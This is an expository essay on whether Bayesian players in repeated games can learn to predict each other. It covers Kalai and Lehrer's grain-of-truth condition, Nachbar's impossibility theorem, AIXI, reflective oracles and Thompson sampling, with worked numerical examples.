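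Kalai and Lehrer (1991) prove in *Subjective Equilibrium in Repeated Games* that, under perfect monitoring, play in such a situation still resembles that of a Nash equilibrium. The proof changes the players' strategies so that they would react to a deviation as the deviating player expected. In the example, both strategies are replaced with grim trigger. The players still cooperate in every round, but now each is right about the other, and neither can gain by changing. Perfect monitoring matters because the others can react this way only if they can see who deviated.

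The full theorem combines these steps. Each player plays a best response to its beliefs, and merging makes those beliefs nearly correct about future play. Changing the players' reactions to deviations then gives an approximate Nash equilibrium with nearly the same play. So for every ε above zero, with probability 1 there comes a round after which the play is within ε of the play of some ε-Nash equilibrium. In Sandroni's version of the definition, "within ε" means that the probability of any event differs by at most ε. The timing of this round depends on how the game unfolds, so the players cannot know in advance when it will come.

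The conclusion therefore concerns the path of play, not the strategies. The two unconditional cooperators satisfy every condition of the theorem but may never find out that they could defect without punishment, because neither has any reason to try.

### Which equilibrium, and which priors?

The theorem does not determine which equilibrium the players approach. In the grim-trigger example, suppose each player assigns probability 0.95 to the other defecting in round 1 and spreads the rest over defecting at later dates and cooperating permanently. Defecting in round 1 is worth at least 0.95 × 10 + 0.05 × 12 = 10.1, and cooperating in round 1 is worth at most 0.95 × 9 + 0.05 × 20 = 9.55, so both players defect in every round. Their beliefs contain a grain of truth, their predictions are correct, and they play a Nash equilibrium, but each gets 10 instead of the 20 that the more optimistic players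 got.

Kalai and Lehrer also assume priors that satisfy the condition, without explaining how players would come to have them. The condition is easy to satisfy if each player is already certain that the other will play its part in a particular Nash equilibrium, but then, as Wyeth and colleagues observe, the players have nothing to learn.

Matching pennies shows why suitable priors can be hard to find. If neither player randomized and both satisfied absolute continuity, each would learn to predict the other's next move almost with certainty. Both would then win nearly every round, which is impossible because only one player can win each round. So if both satisfy absolute continuity, at least one must keep randomizing, but a player that maximizes its payoff never gains by randomizing. Wyeth and colleagues construct priors that satisfy absolute continuity in every computable repeated game, while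 *Impossibility of predicting* (2012) describes simple games of incomplete information in which rational players almost never learn to predict each other, even approximately.

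## Why do broad beliefs about other players tend to leave out the players who hold them?

In repeated matching pennies, two players who never randomize cannot both learn to predict each other, because only one of them can win each round. Giving the players a larger hypothesis class often does not fix this.

The economist John Nachbar gives a simple example in *Prediction, Optimization, and Learning in Repeated Games* (1996). Each player thinks that the other always shows heads, always shows tails, or tosses a fair coin in every round, and gives each hypothesis some weight. If the mismatcher shows heads in the first round, the matcher rules out "always tails" and from then on expects heads more than tails. So the matcher's best response is to pick a side for the first round and then show whichever side the mismatcher showed first. The mismatcher's best response after the first round is to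 show the opposite of the matcher's first side. None of the three hypotheses describes a player who follows either strategy.

Suppose both show heads in round 1. The matcher wins that round, then keeps showing heads while the mismatcher shows tails forever. The mismatcher predicts every move correctly. The matcher has seen heads followed by tails, which only the fair coin can produce. It is therefore certain that it faces a fair coin, however many tails follow. The other openings work out similarly, and whoever loses the first round wins all the later ones.

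### Adding the missing strategy

We could add the strategies that the players actually used, but this changes the best responses again. Adding strategies can even make a class stop containing its own best responses. Leike and colleagues point out that this happens if we add tit for tat to the grim triggers with different dates.

For example, suppose that a player with a discount factor of 0.9 gives weight 0.9 to an opponent that defects from round 1 onward, and nearly all the rest to tit for tat. With the same payoffs as before, three ways of playing are worth:

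| Player's strategy | Against constant defection | Against tit for tat | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always defect | 10 | 12 | 10.2 |
| Tit for tat | 9 | 20 | 10.1 |
| Defect once, then cooperate for good if the opponent cooperated in round 1, otherwise keep defecting | 10 | 19.2 | 10.9 |

The last strategy is the best response, but it lies outside the enlarged class. Unlike tit for tat, it defects first, and unlike a grim trigger, it can return to cooperation after a defection.

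Nachbar explains why this tends to happen when a limit on complexity defines the class. A best response has to use whatever the player might learn about its opponent, which usually takes a more complicated strategy than any the player is trying to tell apart. Against opponents without memory, for instance, the player needs a memory to find out which one it faces. Adding more complicated opponents makes the best response more complicated too. The statistician A. P. Dawid had made a similar observation about forecasting in 1985. It causes no contradiction when the forecaster studies the weather, because the weather does not have to be as complicated as the forecaster.

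Including every strategy in the class does not work either. For any method of forecasting the opponent's next move, some strategy always plays whichever of two actions the method assigns the lower probability, so the forecast is off by at least one half in every round. No prior therefore lets a player learn to predict every possible opponent. The class has to be small enough to learn and still contain the players' best responses.

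### Nachbar's theorem

Nachbar proved that in many games no class can do both, unless it is tailored to the game in some way. He published the first version in 1997 and a more general one in 2005. The details here follow *Beliefs in Repeated Games* (Nachbar, 2003), a draft of the second paper.

The theorem covers two-player games in which neither player has a weakly dominant action, meaning one that is at least as good as every other action whatever the opponent does. If the players are impatient enough, this is the only condition on the game. For the theorem to hold however patient the players are, the payoff a player can guarantee with a single fixed action must be lower than its minmax payoff. The minmax payoff is the lowest payoff an opponent can hold a player to when the player knows the opponent's probabilities and responds optimally. In matching pennies, a fixed action guarantees 0,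 while the minmax payoff is 1/2. Rock-paper-scissors and many coordination games also satisfy this condition. The prisoner's dilemma satisfies neither condition, because defection is dominant and guarantees the minmax payoff of 1. The theorem therefore does not rule out Kalai and Lehrer's class of grim triggers.

Wyeth and colleagues list four requirements that the theorem shows to be incompatible:

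| Requirement | What it means |
|---|---|
| Learnability | When both players use strategies from the class, each player's forecasts for the next round become accurate, except in a vanishing share of rounds. |
| Caution and symmetry | If the class contains a strategy, it also contains simple variants, such as one that follows the same rule but swaps heads and tails. What one player might do, the other might do too. |
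| Purity | For every randomizing strategy, the class contains a deterministic one that only takes actions to which the randomizing strategy gives at least some fixed probability. |
| Consistency | However small ε is, the class contains a strategy for each player that is within ε of the best response to its beliefs, after every history that the player considers possible. |

Nachbar himself counts three requirements, because he treats caution, symmetry and purity as a single diversity condition. This condition is weak. It holds for a class that contains only "always heads" and "always tails", for the class of all strategies that remember a given number of rounds, and for the class of all strategies that a computer program could carry out, though not for a class that contains only the fair coin. Two players who are each certain of the other's strategy in a Nash equilibrium meet the learnability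 and consistency requirements but usually fail the diversity condition.

If the first three requirements hold, consistency fails completely. In the loose wording of the published version's abstract (Nachbar, 2005), neither player anticipates any of the other's best responses.

### Evil twins

The proof is easiest to follow in a game where two firms repeatedly choose between two markets. A firm earns 1 if it is alone in its market and 0 if the other firm is there too. Suppose firm 1 considers using a deterministic strategy s from the class. By symmetry, firm 1 must also consider it possible that firm 2 uses s. If both did, they would choose the same market in every round. By learnability, firm 1 would learn to predict this and would see that it could earn more by switching. But a best response has to remain optimal after every history that the player considers possible, and this history is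 one of them. So s is not a best response to firm 1's beliefs, even if firm 2 never uses it.

Nachbar calls the opponent's strategy in this argument the evil twin of s. In the market game, the evil twin is an exact copy of s. In matching pennies, the evil twin of the matcher's strategy follows the same rule but shows the other side of the coin.

The argument extends to strategies that randomize. A player who maximizes its payoff randomizes only between actions it considers equally good, so a deterministic strategy that always picks one of them would do just as well. By purity, the class contains such a strategy. But no deterministic strategy in the class is a best response, so the randomizing strategy is not one either.

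Letting players settle for nearly optimal payoffs does not help much in escaping the result. Suppose the game is matching pennies and, for each strategy in the class, the class also contains a deterministic version that always shows the likelier side. Nachbar's bounds then imply that every strategy in the class falls short of the best response by about 0.25 or more after some history that the player considers possible. The 1997 paper had largely left open whether players could escape the result by both randomizing and accepting nearly optimal payoffs.

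In the market game, no beliefs let a player both find a deterministic strategy optimal and learn to predict an opponent who uses a similar one. The player's beliefs must therefore give too little weight to the possibility of such an opponent. Nachbar concludes that some naivety is unavoidable, although it may seem reasonable to require that a player who finds a strategy optimal should think its opponent might use a similar one.

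### What a defender of Bayesian learning can give up

Learning can still succeed despite the theorem. Sandroni's two players reached an equilibrium of their coordination game, although each believed that the other randomized with a fixed but unknown probability in every round. Their beliefs were inconsistent because each player's own behaviour depended on the history of play, yet each was certain that the other's did not. Nachbar remarks that in such models it is as if each player were certain of being more sophisticated than its opponent.

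Giving up consistency in this way has mixed results. In matching pennies, players with these beliefs each come to expect heads and tails with equal probability, and the long-run frequencies match the equilibrium. But the moves typically follow a pattern that neither player notices. In some games with more than two actions, the frequencies never converge, and the cycles are obvious to an outside observer.

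Nachbar would rather keep consistency and learnability and give up the diversity condition. His version of the condition ignores payoffs, and he thinks a better theory of how prudent players form beliefs might use them to justify a less diverse class. But he also sees a reason to want diversity, because a player whose class leaves out simple variants can be wrong round after round without noticing that its opponent is playing a familiar strategy with the sides swapped. And if a class leaves out exactly the strategies that cause trouble, the players are already part of the way to an equilibrium before the game starts. Dropping symmetry alone may not be enough. If one player's class contains the deterministic strategies of machines with finite memory and the other's contains those of all programs, consistency still fails whenever the classes are learnable.

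Wyeth and colleagues instead drop the purity requirement. They use a reflective oracle to build a class of strategies that meets the other three requirements, but some of the randomizing strategies in the class have no deterministic counterpart in it.

Another option is to weaken learnability. The economist Thomas Norman argues that convergence to Nash equilibrium requires players to learn only optimal play, not every strategy in the class. Norman (2022) shows that this weaker requirement is compatible with consistency in many of the games that Nachbar's theorem covers, including coordination games. The market game suggests why coordination games are easier. When two firms keep choosing the same market, neither earns anything, so a rival that optimizes has a reason to stop copying the other firm. In matching pennies, the evil twin has no reason to stop because it wins every round.

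Another response changes what the players are supposed to learn. In *The Truth is in the Eye of the Beholder*, Yaw Nyarko argues that in games with incomplete information, we should expect the players' beliefs, rather than their actual strategies, to form a Nash equilibrium. He says that Nachbar's conflict between prediction and optimization disappears under an additional condition. In matching pennies, for example, both players could correctly regard the other's next move as a coin toss if that move depends on payoffs they cannot see. Nachbar agrees that players in such games need to learn only how the opponent's strategy depends on its type, but he reports that a version of his theorem then applies to these type-dependent strategies.

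### Payoffs that never tie

Private payoffs can also make prediction harder. In *On the impossibility of predicting the behavior of rational agents*, Foster and Young (2001) start with a game such as matching pennies and add a small random amount, drawn from a continuous distribution, to the payoffs. Each player knows its own payoffs but not the other's.

Suppose the matcher earns 1 + a for matching on heads and 1 for matching on tails. If it expects the mismatcher to play heads with probability q, heads is worth (1 + a)q and tails is worth 1 − q, so it is indifferent only if q = 1/(2 + a). For simplicity, suppose also that the matcher cares only about the current round and that its beliefs about the mismatcher do not depend on a. After any given history it has one value of q, so at most one value of a would make it indifferent. There are only countably many finite histories, but a can be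 any number in an interval. The probability that a is one of these values is therefore zero, and the matcher almost certainly never randomizes.

The same is true of the mismatcher, so the players are again deterministic and cannot both learn to predict each other. Foster and Young state that in some games this holds whatever learning rule the players use, so it does not depend on Bayes' rule or on how diverse the players' beliefs are. They describe a feedback loop in which a player acts on its prediction, and the opponent sees the action and may change its behaviour, making the prediction wrong. As a result, some predicted probabilities are substantially wrong in a positive fraction of rounds.

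The random amounts can be very small, but other details matter:

- The distribution has to be continuous. If a could only be a whole number of cents, a player's beliefs might make it exactly indifferent. Wyeth and colleagues avoid the result partly for this reason. Their class is countable, so it has no room for payoffs altered by arbitrary real numbers, and their oracle can adjust beliefs so that two actions have exactly the same value.
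- The payoffs have to stay the same throughout the game. If each player's payoffs changed at random in every round, its choices could look like coin tosses to the other player, and a forecast of one half could be correct. Harsanyi had used private random payoffs in 1973 to explain randomization in this way.
- The players have to maximize exactly. If a is 0.01 and the mismatcher shows each side with equal probability, heads is worth 0.505 to the matcher and tails 0.5. Randomizing evenly costs the matcher 0.0025 per round, or 0.025 over the whole game with a discount factor of 0.9. A player who does not mind losing this much can keep randomizing.

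Removing the perturbation makes randomizing possible but does not explain why the players would do it. In Nachbar's example with three hypotheses, continuing to toss a fair coin is optimal for both players only if each is already certain that the other is doing the same.

### Programs that simulate each other

The players so far have had to infer each other's strategies from past moves. If each could instead read and run the other's program, the programs might never finish simulating each other. Suppose the matcher's program runs the mismatcher's and shows the same side, while the mismatcher's program runs the matcher's and shows the opposite side. The matcher's program simulates the mismatcher's, which simulates the matcher's, and so on, so neither ever shows a coin.

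A time limit ends the regress but gives one player an advantage. If the matcher's program stops after a thousand steps and shows heads, a mismatcher with a much larger limit can run the whole simulation, find that the matcher shows heads, and show tails. The two programs can't both predict each other this way, because each would need more computing time than the other. Leike and colleagues similarly point out that a Bayesian agent usually has to be more powerful than its environment when learning about it.

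Ken Binmore had raised this problem in *Modeling Rational Players* (1987). As Nachbar describes it, Binmore treated a player in a one-shot game as a procedure that reads a description of the opponent's procedure and then chooses an action. The ideal procedure would choose a best response to every possible opponent. No procedure can do this in matching pennies, even if it can randomize. For any matcher, we can design a mismatcher that works out how the matcher will respond to it, then shows tails if the matcher shows heads with probability at least one half, and heads otherwise. The matcher wins at most half the time against this mismatcher, even though the mismatcher does not randomize and the matcher could have won every time by showing the same side.

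Binmore compared such difficulties to the halting problem, the problem of determining whether a given program will ever stop, which no program can solve in every case. Nachbar adds that an ideal procedure may not exist even in games that have an equilibrium without randomization, because there are too many possible opponents. The economist David Canning showed in 1992 that restricting the set of procedures solves the problem in many of these games, because the set then contains the best responses to its own members. But the restriction has to include a rule for choosing between equilibria, much as a class that avoids Nachbar's theorem by being less diverse has some of the equilibrium built into it.

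The same reasoning applies to a learner with unlimited computing power. Suppose a matcher gives positive weight to every strategy that a program can carry out. If a program could compute the matcher's best response, another program could run it and show the opposite side in every round. This second program would be the evil twin of the matcher's strategy. Because the matcher gives it positive weight, the matcher would learn to predict it and then want to show the other side, so the strategy could not have been a best response. Therefore, no program can compute the matcher's best response. A second learner of the same kind, playing as the mismatcher, would then use a strategy outside the first one's class.

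AIXI is in a similar position because it considers only environments whose probabilities some program can approximate from below. If two AIXIs play a game, each is part of the other's environment. Suppose a program could approximate from below the probability of each action the second AIXI might take. AIXI does not randomize, so these probabilities are all 0 or 1. We could run the program until its estimate for one action passed one half, and we would then know what the second AIXI would do. This would make AIXI computable, which it is not. So no such program exists, and the first AIXI gives no weight to the environment that contains the second.

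This means the first AIXI is not guaranteed to learn to predict the second, but it still may. For example, if the second AIXI cooperated in every round of a prisoner's dilemma, the first could learn to expect this, because a very simple program produces the same moves. In matching pennies, however, the two AIXIs are again players who never randomize, so at least one of them must fail to learn what the other will do.

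## Can a set of strategies contain the best responses to beliefs about itself?

Two AIXIs are not guaranteed to learn to predict each other, because each one's best response is outside the class of environments that the other considers. More computing power does not fix this. If both had a halting oracle, an imaginary device that can tell whether any ordinary program will ever stop, each could predict every ordinary program, but not always another program that used the oracle.

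*Reflective Oracles* (Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano, 2015) describes a different kind of oracle, which answers questions about programs that can consult the same oracle. The oracle avoids contradictions by answering some questions at random. Later work used this kind of oracle to build a large class of strategies that contains the best responses to beliefs about the class, so Kalai and Lehrer's theorem applies to many more games.

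### Questions with random answers

A query to the oracle consists of a program and a threshold p between 0 and 1, and it asks whether the program outputs 1 with probability greater than p. The program can toss coins, and it can send queries to the oracle while it runs. For now, suppose that it always stops and outputs either 0 or 1. An oracle is reflective if it follows these rules for every such program:

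| Probability that the program outputs 1 | Oracle's answer |
|---|---|
| Above p | Always yes |
| Below p | Always no |
| Exactly p | Yes or no, with any probabilities |

If a program repeats a query, the oracle draws a new random answer each time.

The rules would contradict themselves if the oracle always had to give a definite answer. A program could query the oracle about whether its own probability of outputting 1 is above one half, then output 0 if the answer is yes and 1 if the answer is no. A standard theorem of computability theory lets a program use its own code in this way. If the oracle always answered yes, the program would always output 0, and if it always answered no, the program would always output 1, so either answer would be wrong.

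Now let the oracle answer yes with probability x, so that the program outputs 1 with probability 1 − x. If x is above one half, then 1 − x is below one half, and the oracle should always answer no. If x is below one half, it should always answer yes. Both cases are contradictory, so x must be exactly one half. The program then outputs 1 with probability one half, the only case in which the rules allow a random answer. Every reflective oracle must therefore answer this query with a fair coin toss. If the program used a threshold of 0.3 instead, the oracle would have to answer yes with probability 0.7.

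The program cannot force a contradiction by querying the oracle several times. If it asks three times and does the opposite of what the majority of the answers suggest, x = 1/2 is still consistent. For any fixed number of queries, the program's output probability changes continuously with x, so it cannot jump over the threshold. A program that could read x directly could cause a contradiction by outputting 0 whenever x is at least 1/2 and 1 otherwise. But programs receive only individual answers, and no finite number of answers reveals x exactly.

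### Why a reflective oracle exists

The oracle has to answer infinitely many queries, and the right answer to one may depend on the answers to others. Fallenstein and colleagues use a fixed-point theorem to prove that consistent answers exist.

Imagine a table with a probability of "yes" for every query and a probability of outputting 1 for every program. We can revise the table in these ways:

- If a program is about to toss a coin, its new probability is the average of the probabilities listed for the two ways it could continue. If it is about to send a query, the average is weighted by the listed probability of each answer.
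- If a program is about to stop, its new probability is 1 or 0, depending on its output.
- For each query, the new probability of "yes" is 1 if the program's listed probability is above the threshold and 0 if it is below. If the two are equal, any probability will do.

A table that is one of its own permitted revisions describes a reflective oracle. An infinite-dimensional version of Kakutani's fixed-point theorem guarantees that such a table exists if every table has a permitted revision, any average of two permitted revisions is also permitted, and being a permitted revision is preserved under limits. The averaging condition is why the oracle may answer randomly at the threshold. If it could answer only a definite yes or no there, the average of the two would not be permitted.

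For a finite set of queries that refer only to one another, with a limit on the number of calls, the existence of Nash equilibria is enough to show that consistent answers exist. Fallenstein and colleagues turn the queries into a game in which every equilibrium gives consistent answers. The program that contradicts the oracle becomes a game with three players. The first player's probability of choosing 1 is the oracle's probability of answering yes. The second and third players play a variant of matching pennies, with payoffs that make the second choose 1 with the same probability as the first. The first player receives 1/2 for choosing 0. For choosing 1, it receives 1 if the second player chooses 0 and nothing otherwise. In equilibrium, the first and second players both choose 1 with probability 1/2.

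### Players that consult the oracle

With such an oracle, two programs can respond to each other without simulating each other. In matching pennies, let x be the matcher's probability of showing heads and y the mismatcher's. The matcher does better by showing heads if y is above one half. It therefore queries the oracle about a program that compares the payoffs from heads and tails and, in this game, outputs 1 with probability y. The query is whether that probability is above one half. The mismatcher makes a similar query about a program that outputs 1 with probability 1 − x. Each player shows heads if the answer is yes.

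If y were above one half, the matcher would always show heads. The mismatcher would then always show tails, and y would be 0. If y were below one half, the matcher would always show tails, the mismatcher would always show heads, and y would be 1. Both cases are contradictory, so y is one half, and similar reasoning shows that x is too. All the randomness here comes from the oracle. Each player makes a single query and then acts, so the infinite regress of simulations never starts.

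Fallenstein and colleagues prove that this works in any game played once with finitely many players and rational payoffs. If all the players choose this way, they play a Nash equilibrium. Conversely, for every Nash equilibrium of the game, some reflective oracle makes the players choose it. In Sandroni's coordination game, for example, one oracle leads to top and left, another leads to bottom and right, and under a third, one player chooses top with probability 1/3 and the other chooses left with probability 1/3.

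### Building the class

In these one-round games the players know each other's programs, so they have nothing to learn. Fallenstein, Soares and Taylor (2015), in *Reflective variants of Solomonoff induction and AIXI*, moved on to agents that act over many rounds, because the environments AIXI considers cannot contain other systems as powerful as AIXI. They stated without proof that an agent can use a reflective oracle to find its best response. Leike and colleagues proved this in 2016 and applied the method to the grain of truth problem. Wyeth and colleagues later filled in and extended their argument.

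The construction fixes one reflective oracle. The class consists of every strategy that a program with access to this oracle can carry out by reading the history and outputting an action, perhaps at random. It contains every computable strategy, including tit for tat and all the grim triggers. There are only countably many programs, so a prior can give positive weight to every strategy in the class.

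Some programs never stop, and no program can identify all of them, so it is not obvious how to list only the programs that define a strategy. The oracle solves this problem too. Suppose that after some history a program shows heads with probability 0.3, shows tails with probability 0.5, and otherwise runs forever. The oracle answers as if the program showed heads with some fixed probability between 0.3 and 0.5, and tails otherwise. Every program then defines a strategy, and a list of all programs covers the whole class.

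Given a history, a player can find the probability of any action under any of these strategies without running the program. It asks whether the probability is above 1/2, then, depending on the answer, whether it is above 1/4 or above 3/4, halving the range each time. Ten queries determine the probability to within a thousandth.

The player's belief about an opponent is a mixture of all these strategies, weighted by the prior. Bayesian learning requires the mixture to give every history at least w times the probability that a strategy with weight w gives it. The player can also use the mixture only if some program with the oracle can compute the mixture's predictions.

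This is straightforward if the weights sum to 1 and a program can calculate them to any precision. It is harder for weights like AIXI's, which depend on the length of the shortest program. These weights sum to less than 1, and programs can only approximate them from below. To predict the next action, the player must divide by the probability of the history so far, and if it underestimates this probability, the result may be too high. Wyeth and colleagues solve this with a program that uses its own code to query the oracle for what it predicted in earlier rounds, and divides by that. The result may not be exactly the weighted average of the strategies, but it belongs to the class and satisfies the inequality.

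The last step is to find a best response to the mixture. The player can estimate the value of each action by planning far enough ahead, since discounting makes later payoffs negligible. But estimates cannot establish a tie, because the values of heads and tails may agree to a thousand decimal places and still differ in the next. The player therefore makes the same kind of query as in the single-round game. The oracle's answer identifies the better action if there is one, and may be random if the two are equally good, in which case either is optimal. A program with the oracle can carry out this strategy, so the best response is in the class.

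### Learning in a known game

Each player can now have a prior over the whole class, play a best response to it, and still give positive weight to the strategies the others use. Wyeth and colleagues use this to satisfy the conditions of Kalai and Lehrer's theorem, so the theorem's conclusion holds for Bayesian players with these beliefs in any computable repeated game the theorem covers.

In repeated matching pennies, players who care little about the future come to play heads and tails with nearly equal probability. They can randomize only if their beliefs give heads and tails exactly the same expected value. The oracle can create these ties by dividing the probability of programs that never stop between heads and tails. Suppose the programs that stop give heads a total probability of 0.47 and tails 0.45, and the remaining 0.08 belongs to programs that never stop. If the oracle assigns 0.03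 of this to heads and 0.05 to tails, the matcher expects each side with probability exactly one half, and the oracle can answer its next query randomly.

*New paper* (MIRI, 2016) announced that Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein had resolved a long-standing open problem in game theory, but their published argument was incomplete. They had written that convergence in known repeated games follows immediately from Kalai and Lehrer's result. According to Wyeth and colleagues, who include two of the three original authors, the earlier paper neither constructed the required class of strategies explicitly nor proved that it meets Kalai and Lehrer's conditions. It had focused on unknown games, which need a different kind of player. Wyeth and colleagues' paper adds the construction and proof, and extends the oracle from two possible outputs to any finite number.

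The 2016 paper was peer reviewed for a conference, and Wyeth and colleagues describe their paper as its full version. Their text is dated September 2024 and appeared online in August 2025, when no journal had yet published it. The one correction they listed at that time removes a stray mention of the oracle from an appendix proof and does not affect the results.

### How the class avoids the impossibility theorems

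Nachbar's theorem does not apply to the class built with the oracle because the class fails the purity requirement, under which every randomizing strategy must have a deterministic version in the class.

To see this, we can number all the programs and consider a player who, in round t, asks the oracle whether program t is more likely than not to show heads after the current history, then shows the side that the answer makes less likely. If program t is deterministic, it shows heads with probability 0 or 1, so the oracle's answer is definite and the player certainly shows the other side. Every deterministic strategy in the class therefore differs from the player's strategy in the round with its number, so none of them can be a version of it.

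The player's own program also has a number. In the round with that number, the player asks the oracle about itself and does the opposite of the answer, so the oracle has to answer with a fair coin toss.

Nachbar's argument about evil twins still applies to the deterministic strategies in the class. In matching pennies, each has an evil twin in the class, so none is a best response to the players' beliefs. But the best response the oracle provides randomizes when two actions are tied. A deterministic version would have to break every tie in some fixed way, which no program with the oracle can do.

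Foster and Young's theorem about randomly altered payoffs does not apply, because the construction requires computable payoffs, and payoffs drawn from a continuous distribution are almost certainly not computable. The result therefore does not show that players could learn to predict each other in the games Foster and Young describe. Wyeth and colleagues note that any strategy is computable with the help of some reflective oracle, so in principle one could choose an oracle to fit the payoffs after they are drawn. But the players' shared oracle would then depend on payoffs that are supposed to be private.

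### When the players do not know the game

The players may also have to learn the rules. In Leike and colleagues' setting, each player sees only its own actions, observations and rewards, and does not know how the rewards depend on the players' actions. Its hypotheses are whole environments, each a program with access to the oracle. Such a program can combine any computable game with any number of other players from the class, so the player does not need to know how many other players there are, or whether there are any.

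A Bayesian player can fail to play a best response even when its prior gives the true environment positive weight. Leike and colleagues give an example in matching pennies. The matcher repeats heads, heads, tails, while the mismatcher always shows heads. The matcher wins two thirds of the rounds and the mismatcher one third, although either could win every round by changing its strategy. Neither does, because each player's prior gives a very high probability to a trap in which any departure from its routine means a reward of 0 forever.

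Suppose the matcher gives the trap a weight of 0.99. Staying with the routine earns the matcher an average of 2/3 per round, and it estimates that departing would earn at most 0.01 × 1 = 0.01. As long as the matcher follows the routine, the trap makes the same predictions as the truth, so no evidence reduces the trap's weight. Both players keep playing badly even though they predict their rewards correctly.

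This could not happen if the players knew the game. The mismatcher would then know that choosing by a fair coin flip wins half of the rounds on average against any opponent, so it would not accept winning only a third.

Thompson sampling, which William Thompson proposed in 1933, makes players explore more. The player draws one hypothesis at random, with probabilities equal to the hypotheses' current weights, rather than responding to the average of them all. It acts as if that hypothesis were true for long enough to cover most of the discounted future, then updates the weights and draws again. With a discount factor of 0.9, half of the total weight of future payoffs lies within the next 7 rounds and 95% within the next 29. The trials get longer as the game goes on because the player covers a growing share of this weight.

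If the matcher uses this method against a mismatcher that always shows heads, it draws a hypothesis without the trap about once in every 100 trials. The chance that it has never done so after 500 trials is below 1%. When the matcher draws such a hypothesis, it shows heads instead of tails, wins, and learns that there is no trap.

Thompson sampling is asymptotically optimal in this class, meaning that the expected difference between the most a player can still earn and what it will earn shrinks to zero. If all players use it in the same computable game, the probability that each one's strategy is an ε-best response to the others approaches 1. Wyeth and colleagues show that the players' strategies are themselves in the class, provided that the prior weights sum to 1 and a program with the oracle can calculate them exactly. AIXI's weights do not qualify. They sum to less than 1, so a Thompson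 sampler that uses them might fail to draw any hypothesis, although Leike and colleagues called this shortfall in the sum unimportant when they built their mixture.

The next table compares the two results.

| | Known repeated game | Unknown game |
|---|---|---|
| **What players know at first** | The other players, the possible actions and their own payoffs | Only their own possible actions, observations and rewards |
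| **What they see** | Everyone's actions | Their own observations and rewards |
| **How they choose** | Best response to their beliefs | Thompson sampling |
| **What happens** | With probability 1, play eventually stays close to that of an ε-Nash equilibrium | The probability that each player is using an ε-best response approaches 1 |

The two unconditional cooperators who each feared a grim trigger satisfy the conclusion for known games. They would not satisfy the one for unknown games, because either could gain by defecting, so their strategies are not best responses to each other. Players who use Thompson sampling would eventually test whether defection brings punishment. But they typically still do not learn what would happen after histories that never occur, so their strategies may be poor responses after those histories.

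Exploration can cause losses that the theorem does not measure. Suppose a Thompson sampler has been cooperating with an opponent that uses grim trigger. As long as the sampler cooperates, it cannot rule out that the opponent cooperates unconditionally. At some point it will almost certainly draw that hypothesis and defect, which ends cooperation for good. With a discount factor of 0.9, the value of the rest of the game falls from 20 to about 10. The sampler is still asymptotically optimal, because once the opponent defects forever, the best it can do is defect too.

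### What limit-computability offers

No program can compute a reflective oracle, but Leike and colleagues prove that at least one is limit-computable. This means a program can produce an endless series of estimates of each of the oracle's answers that converges to the right value. Whether a given program stops is limit-computable too. We can run it, estimate "never stops" for as long as it keeps going, and change the estimate if it stops. The estimate is eventually right, but while it is still "never stops", we cannot tell whether it will change.

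Leike and colleagues approximate the oracle by searching through tables of answers to a list of all queries. At stage k, the search covers the first k queries, allows answer probabilities that are multiples of 2⁻ᵏ, and runs the programs for k steps to check for contradictions. If a table passes, the search tries to refine it and extend it to the next query. If no extension passes, the search goes back and tries a different table. Because a reflective oracle exists, the search can always continue, and each answer converges.

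This improves on the original existence proof, which gave no method for finding an oracle. It also makes the strategies that lead players to equilibrium limit-computable. Leike and colleagues call such a method an anytime algorithm, because it can be stopped at any time to give a preliminary answer, and they suggest that it could lead to practical approaches. But there is no bound on how wrong the preliminary answer may be or on how long a good one takes. A table may pass the check at one stage and fail much later, when the programs have had more time to run. There are also already about 10³⁰ tables at stage 10.

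The theorems apply to players that use the limit itself. Two players that stopped the same search at different times could act on different answers, and the theorems don't show that they would still learn to predict each other.

### Who chooses the oracle?

Even players with perfect oracles can fail to coordinate if their oracles differ. In the coordination game, suppose that the first player's oracle selects the equilibrium at top and left, while the second player's selects the one at bottom and right. If each player assumes that the other has the same oracle, the first plays top, the second plays right, and neither gets anything. Both oracles are reflective, and each player best responds to what its oracle implies about the other, but the players have no shared choice of equilibrium. A theory of how players come to predict each other should explain, among other things, how they arrive at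 one.

This makes the one-round result close to an assumption that the players know which equilibrium they are in. Wyeth and colleagues themselves describe the oracle as selecting a commonly known fixed point of the players' beliefs. Harsanyi's model has a similar difficulty, because the players share the distribution from which Nature draws their types.

The oracle has less influence on the outcome when the players learn over many rounds, because their priors and experience also affect it. Each player's prior covers the whole class, but different players can have different priors. In a coordination game, a player that strongly expects its opponent to play left will play top however the oracle breaks ties. The oracle matters much more in matching pennies, where players can keep randomizing only if it keeps the expected payoffs of each player's two actions exactly equal. Players without an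 oracle fail in this kind of game.

If the players' oracles differ, one player's strategy may lie outside the other's class, in which case the grain of truth is lost. However, every computable strategy is in the class for every oracle, so a player that faces a computable opponent can learn to predict it even though the opponent has no oracle. Wyeth and colleagues leave open whether any other strategies are in the class for every oracle.

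They call the assumption of a shared oracle critical but concede that it is hard to justify. They argue that people have roughly comparable computing power and have to stop reasoning about one another at some point, and that a reflective oracle is one possible model of how this reasoning stops. More speculatively, they suggest that members of a common culture, or the parts of a single mind, might share something like an oracle. The assumption is easier to accept for an agent that predicts its own behaviour, since it can use one oracle for its beliefs about both itself and its environment.

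A common culture could plausibly lead people to the same equilibrium in a coordination game, such as driving on the same side of the road. It is less clear how it could produce the exact ties that matching pennies requires, especially between opponents who gain by misleading each other. If each player has only its own approximation to an oracle, a player's hypothesis class may again omit the other's strategy, and the convergence theorems do not establish how the two will eventually play.

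## Where do players end up when their models of the game are wrong?

Players whose hypothesis classes leave out one another's strategies can still update their beliefs and act on them, and their behaviour may eventually settle. Economists have several equilibrium concepts to describe where it can settle, which differ mainly in how much the players must be right about.

### Firms that do not know they have rivals

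*Subjective Games and Equilibria* (Kalai and Lehrer, 1995) replaces knowledge of the game with each player's own assessment of it. A player models only how its surroundings respond to its actions, and doesn't have to know what the other players want or even that there are any. In a subjective equilibrium, each player's strategy is a best response to its assessment, and the assessment gives the right probabilities for everything the player actually observes, so new evidence can only strengthen the player's beliefs.

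One of their applications is a Cournot market, in which firms choose how much to produce and total output determines the price. Suppose two firms have no costs and the price is 12 minus their total output. In the single-round Nash equilibrium, each firm produces 4, the price is 4, and each earns 16.

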